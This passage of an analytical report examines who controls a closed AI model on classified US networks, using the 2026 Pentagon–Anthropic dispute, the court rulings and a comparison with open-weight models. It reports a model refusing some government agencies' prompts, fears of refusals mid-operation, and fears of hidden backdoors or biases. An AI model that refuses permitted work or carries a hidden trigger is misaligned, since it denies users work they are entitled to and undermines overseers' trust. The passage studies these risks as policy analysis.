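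These are the developers' advertised prices for their own online services, and the Pentagon could not send classified prompts to DeepSeek's servers. It would have to run the model on secure machines, pay cleared staff to maintain them and cover the cost of the machines' idle hours. Open weights do save the developer's fee, but neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers have published comparable costs, so it is unknown how much of the price difference in the table would remain on a classified network.

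Since the agreements of May 2026, the Pentagon can also make closed suppliers compete with one another, so open weights are not its only source of competition. But CSIS wanted several contractors to compete to adapt and maintain the same model, and with a closed model the Pentagon can arrange that only if the developer agrees.

A strong model is also of limited use without good software around it. In September 2026 an unnamed US official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, so the comparison doesn't show how well AI works on classified networks. The complaint was about the platform's software rather than the quality of its models. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other programs, build agents with it or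 use it inside an email inbox. An open-weight model on the same platform would have had the same limits until someone built those connections.

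## Who controls a closed model once the government is running it?

James Marks warned that the supplier of a closed model can change or restrict it overnight. The best-documented test of his warning on a classified network is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. There the military went on using Claude for months after the two sides broke off relations, and it was the government that finally removed the model. Anthropic still had some power over it, because a supplier can control a model in four ways:

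- **Remote access:** the supplier connects to the running model and alters it or switches it off.
- **Trained behavior:** the supplier trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and it refuses them wherever it runs.
- **Contract terms:** the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes.
- **Future versions:** the supplier decides whether to provide the next model and what to train into it.

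An air gap blocks only remote access.

### The dispute

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage policy, the contractual rules on what a customer may do with the model, and to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic had already loosened the policy for the military, which could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company now gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept two bans, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. He also thought AI enabled kinds of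 surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems on national security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its limits on use. District Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

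Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

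### What the Pentagon feared

Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases or backdoors, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic would need remote access to disable a running model or feed it new data, and the district court found it undisputed that the company had none. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. On March 17, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access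 was not the department's "true concern".

Marks's warning was therefore wrong about Claude on these networks, but it could be partly right about OpenAI, which plans to keep updating its own safeguards around its models there.

A hidden backdoor is harder to dismiss. Judge Lin noted that nothing in the official record explained why the Pentagon's tests would miss hidden biases. The government could have answered that no test is sure to find a secret trigger, but that is true of every supplier's models, including open-weight ones. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

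### Refusals, promises and new versions

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit noted in its September ruling on the dispute that restrictions Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one 2025 case, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

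A fix could take longer on a classified network, because Anthropic would have to deliver a whole new model. The company therefore cannot add or remove a refusal overnight. The appeals court took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model that refuses a request is still running and can take the next one, but a single refusal in the middle of an operation could do harm.

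The two limits at the center of the dispute were contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see whether the military was following them. Michael still thought they gave the company a role in operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. A commander who meant to honor the contract might find that requirement a serious burden.

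Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion on the news site Bot Mutiny. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Judge Lin noted that Michael had identified nothing the company did to stop it.

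The government had a better argument about control over future versions. Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" for Claude. The appeals court answered that the company shapes the model's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

This power is limited because the Pentagon can reject a new version and keep the old one. Anthropic cannot force a stricter model on it unless testing misses the change, but the company can withhold a better model. In April 2026, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity. News reports soon said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

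### Two courts and two laws

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The courts were reviewing designations made under different laws, and much of their disagreement comes from how Congress worded those laws.

The 2010 law before Judge Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. She held that Congress was concerned with covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Anthropic had never contested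 that right, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse tasks can be a supply chain risk.

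Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive acts, and she did not think the law covered a contractor that honestly enforces its terms. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A lawyer for CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling could turn a defense against foreign spies into a means of coercing American suppliers.

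The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, so both decisions can stand on that point. They conflict over the government's motive. Judge Lin found that officials were retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that they were responding to its refusal of a contract term. Michael's "very close" email supports part of each view. An official who seriously expected sabotage is unlikely to have been finishing a contract with the company he suspected. But the email also suggests that an agreement on terms would have settled the matter, whatever Anthropic had said about the government.

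For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors run for it. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to court records (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

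If the decision stands, it shifts control from suppliers to the Pentagon. A developer can still write limits into a contract, but the Pentagon may respond by excluding that developer's products from the whole defense supply chain.

### The cost of leaving

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, so the Pentagon was still doing the rest with a model it had called an unacceptable threat.

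The delay is only a rough measure of how hard it is to replace a model. Judge Lin suspended one of the two designations in March, which may have slowed the replacement, though the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other. The Pentagon also moved some work, including its work on Maven, much faster than the rest.

Michael concluded that the department had relied too heavily on one model. Relying on a single open-weight model would also have been a weakness, though a smaller one. His remedy was to sign up more suppliers, including NVIDIA and Reflection for open-weight models.

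It is unclear what those two companies have fielded. Neither the Pentagon's May announcement nor NVIDIA's plans with Palantir show that their models are in use. The replacements Michael praised in September were ChatGPT and Grok, so at least much of the replacement came from other closed models.

### Would open weights have prevented the dispute?

With an open-weight model, the Pentagon would have had more control over the model's behavior and its future:

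| Means of control | Claude on a classified network | An open-weight model on the same network |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Anthropic has none | The developer has none |
| Trained behavior | Only Anthropic can retrain the model | The Pentagon can retrain it |
| Contract terms | The usage policy applies | The license applies |
| Future versions | Anthropic decides whether to supply them | The developer decides whether to publish them, but the Pentagon can develop its own copy further |

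Under a permissive license, the Pentagon would not have needed anyone's agreement to "all lawful uses". If the developer had objected, the Pentagon could have kept using its copy, with no deadline for moving to another model.

Some licenses restrict how a model can be used. Meta's rules for Llama prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Just before that, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built on Llama despite the ban. Meta could not see or stop what they did with their copy, much as Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy on a classified network. But the Pentagon is subject to American courts, so a license could restrain it more than it restrained those researchers.

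OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that does not restrict military use. The Pentagon could have used gpt-oss for any lawful purpose in February 2026 without asking OpenAI. But it wanted Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he delivered his ultimatum. Open weights would have prevented this dispute only if the Pentagon had been willing to use a different model, and the best open models were behind the leading closed ones and were often Chinese.

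An open-weight developer can also stop publishing new models. Its users would keep the models they had, but those models would no longer improve, which is the problem that worried the D.C. Circuit. Users could train them further or hire another company to do so, but that might not be enough to keep up with the leading models.

Changing models takes work whether they are open or closed. Engineers connect a model to databases and other programs, write instructions that suit it and test the whole system, and they must redo some of this when they replace it. The Pentagon would also have depended on Palantir for Maven whichever model ran inside it. Open weights would have let the Pentagon choose when to switch, but having several closed suppliers on the same network also makes it easier to do without any one of them. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors and that none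 of them had raised Anthropic's concerns.

A government without its own classified cloud or a leading domestic AI developer has less control, because a foreign supplier may keep remote access to the model. In September 2025, Microsoft shut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's servers for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could enforce its terms directly because it ran the servers.
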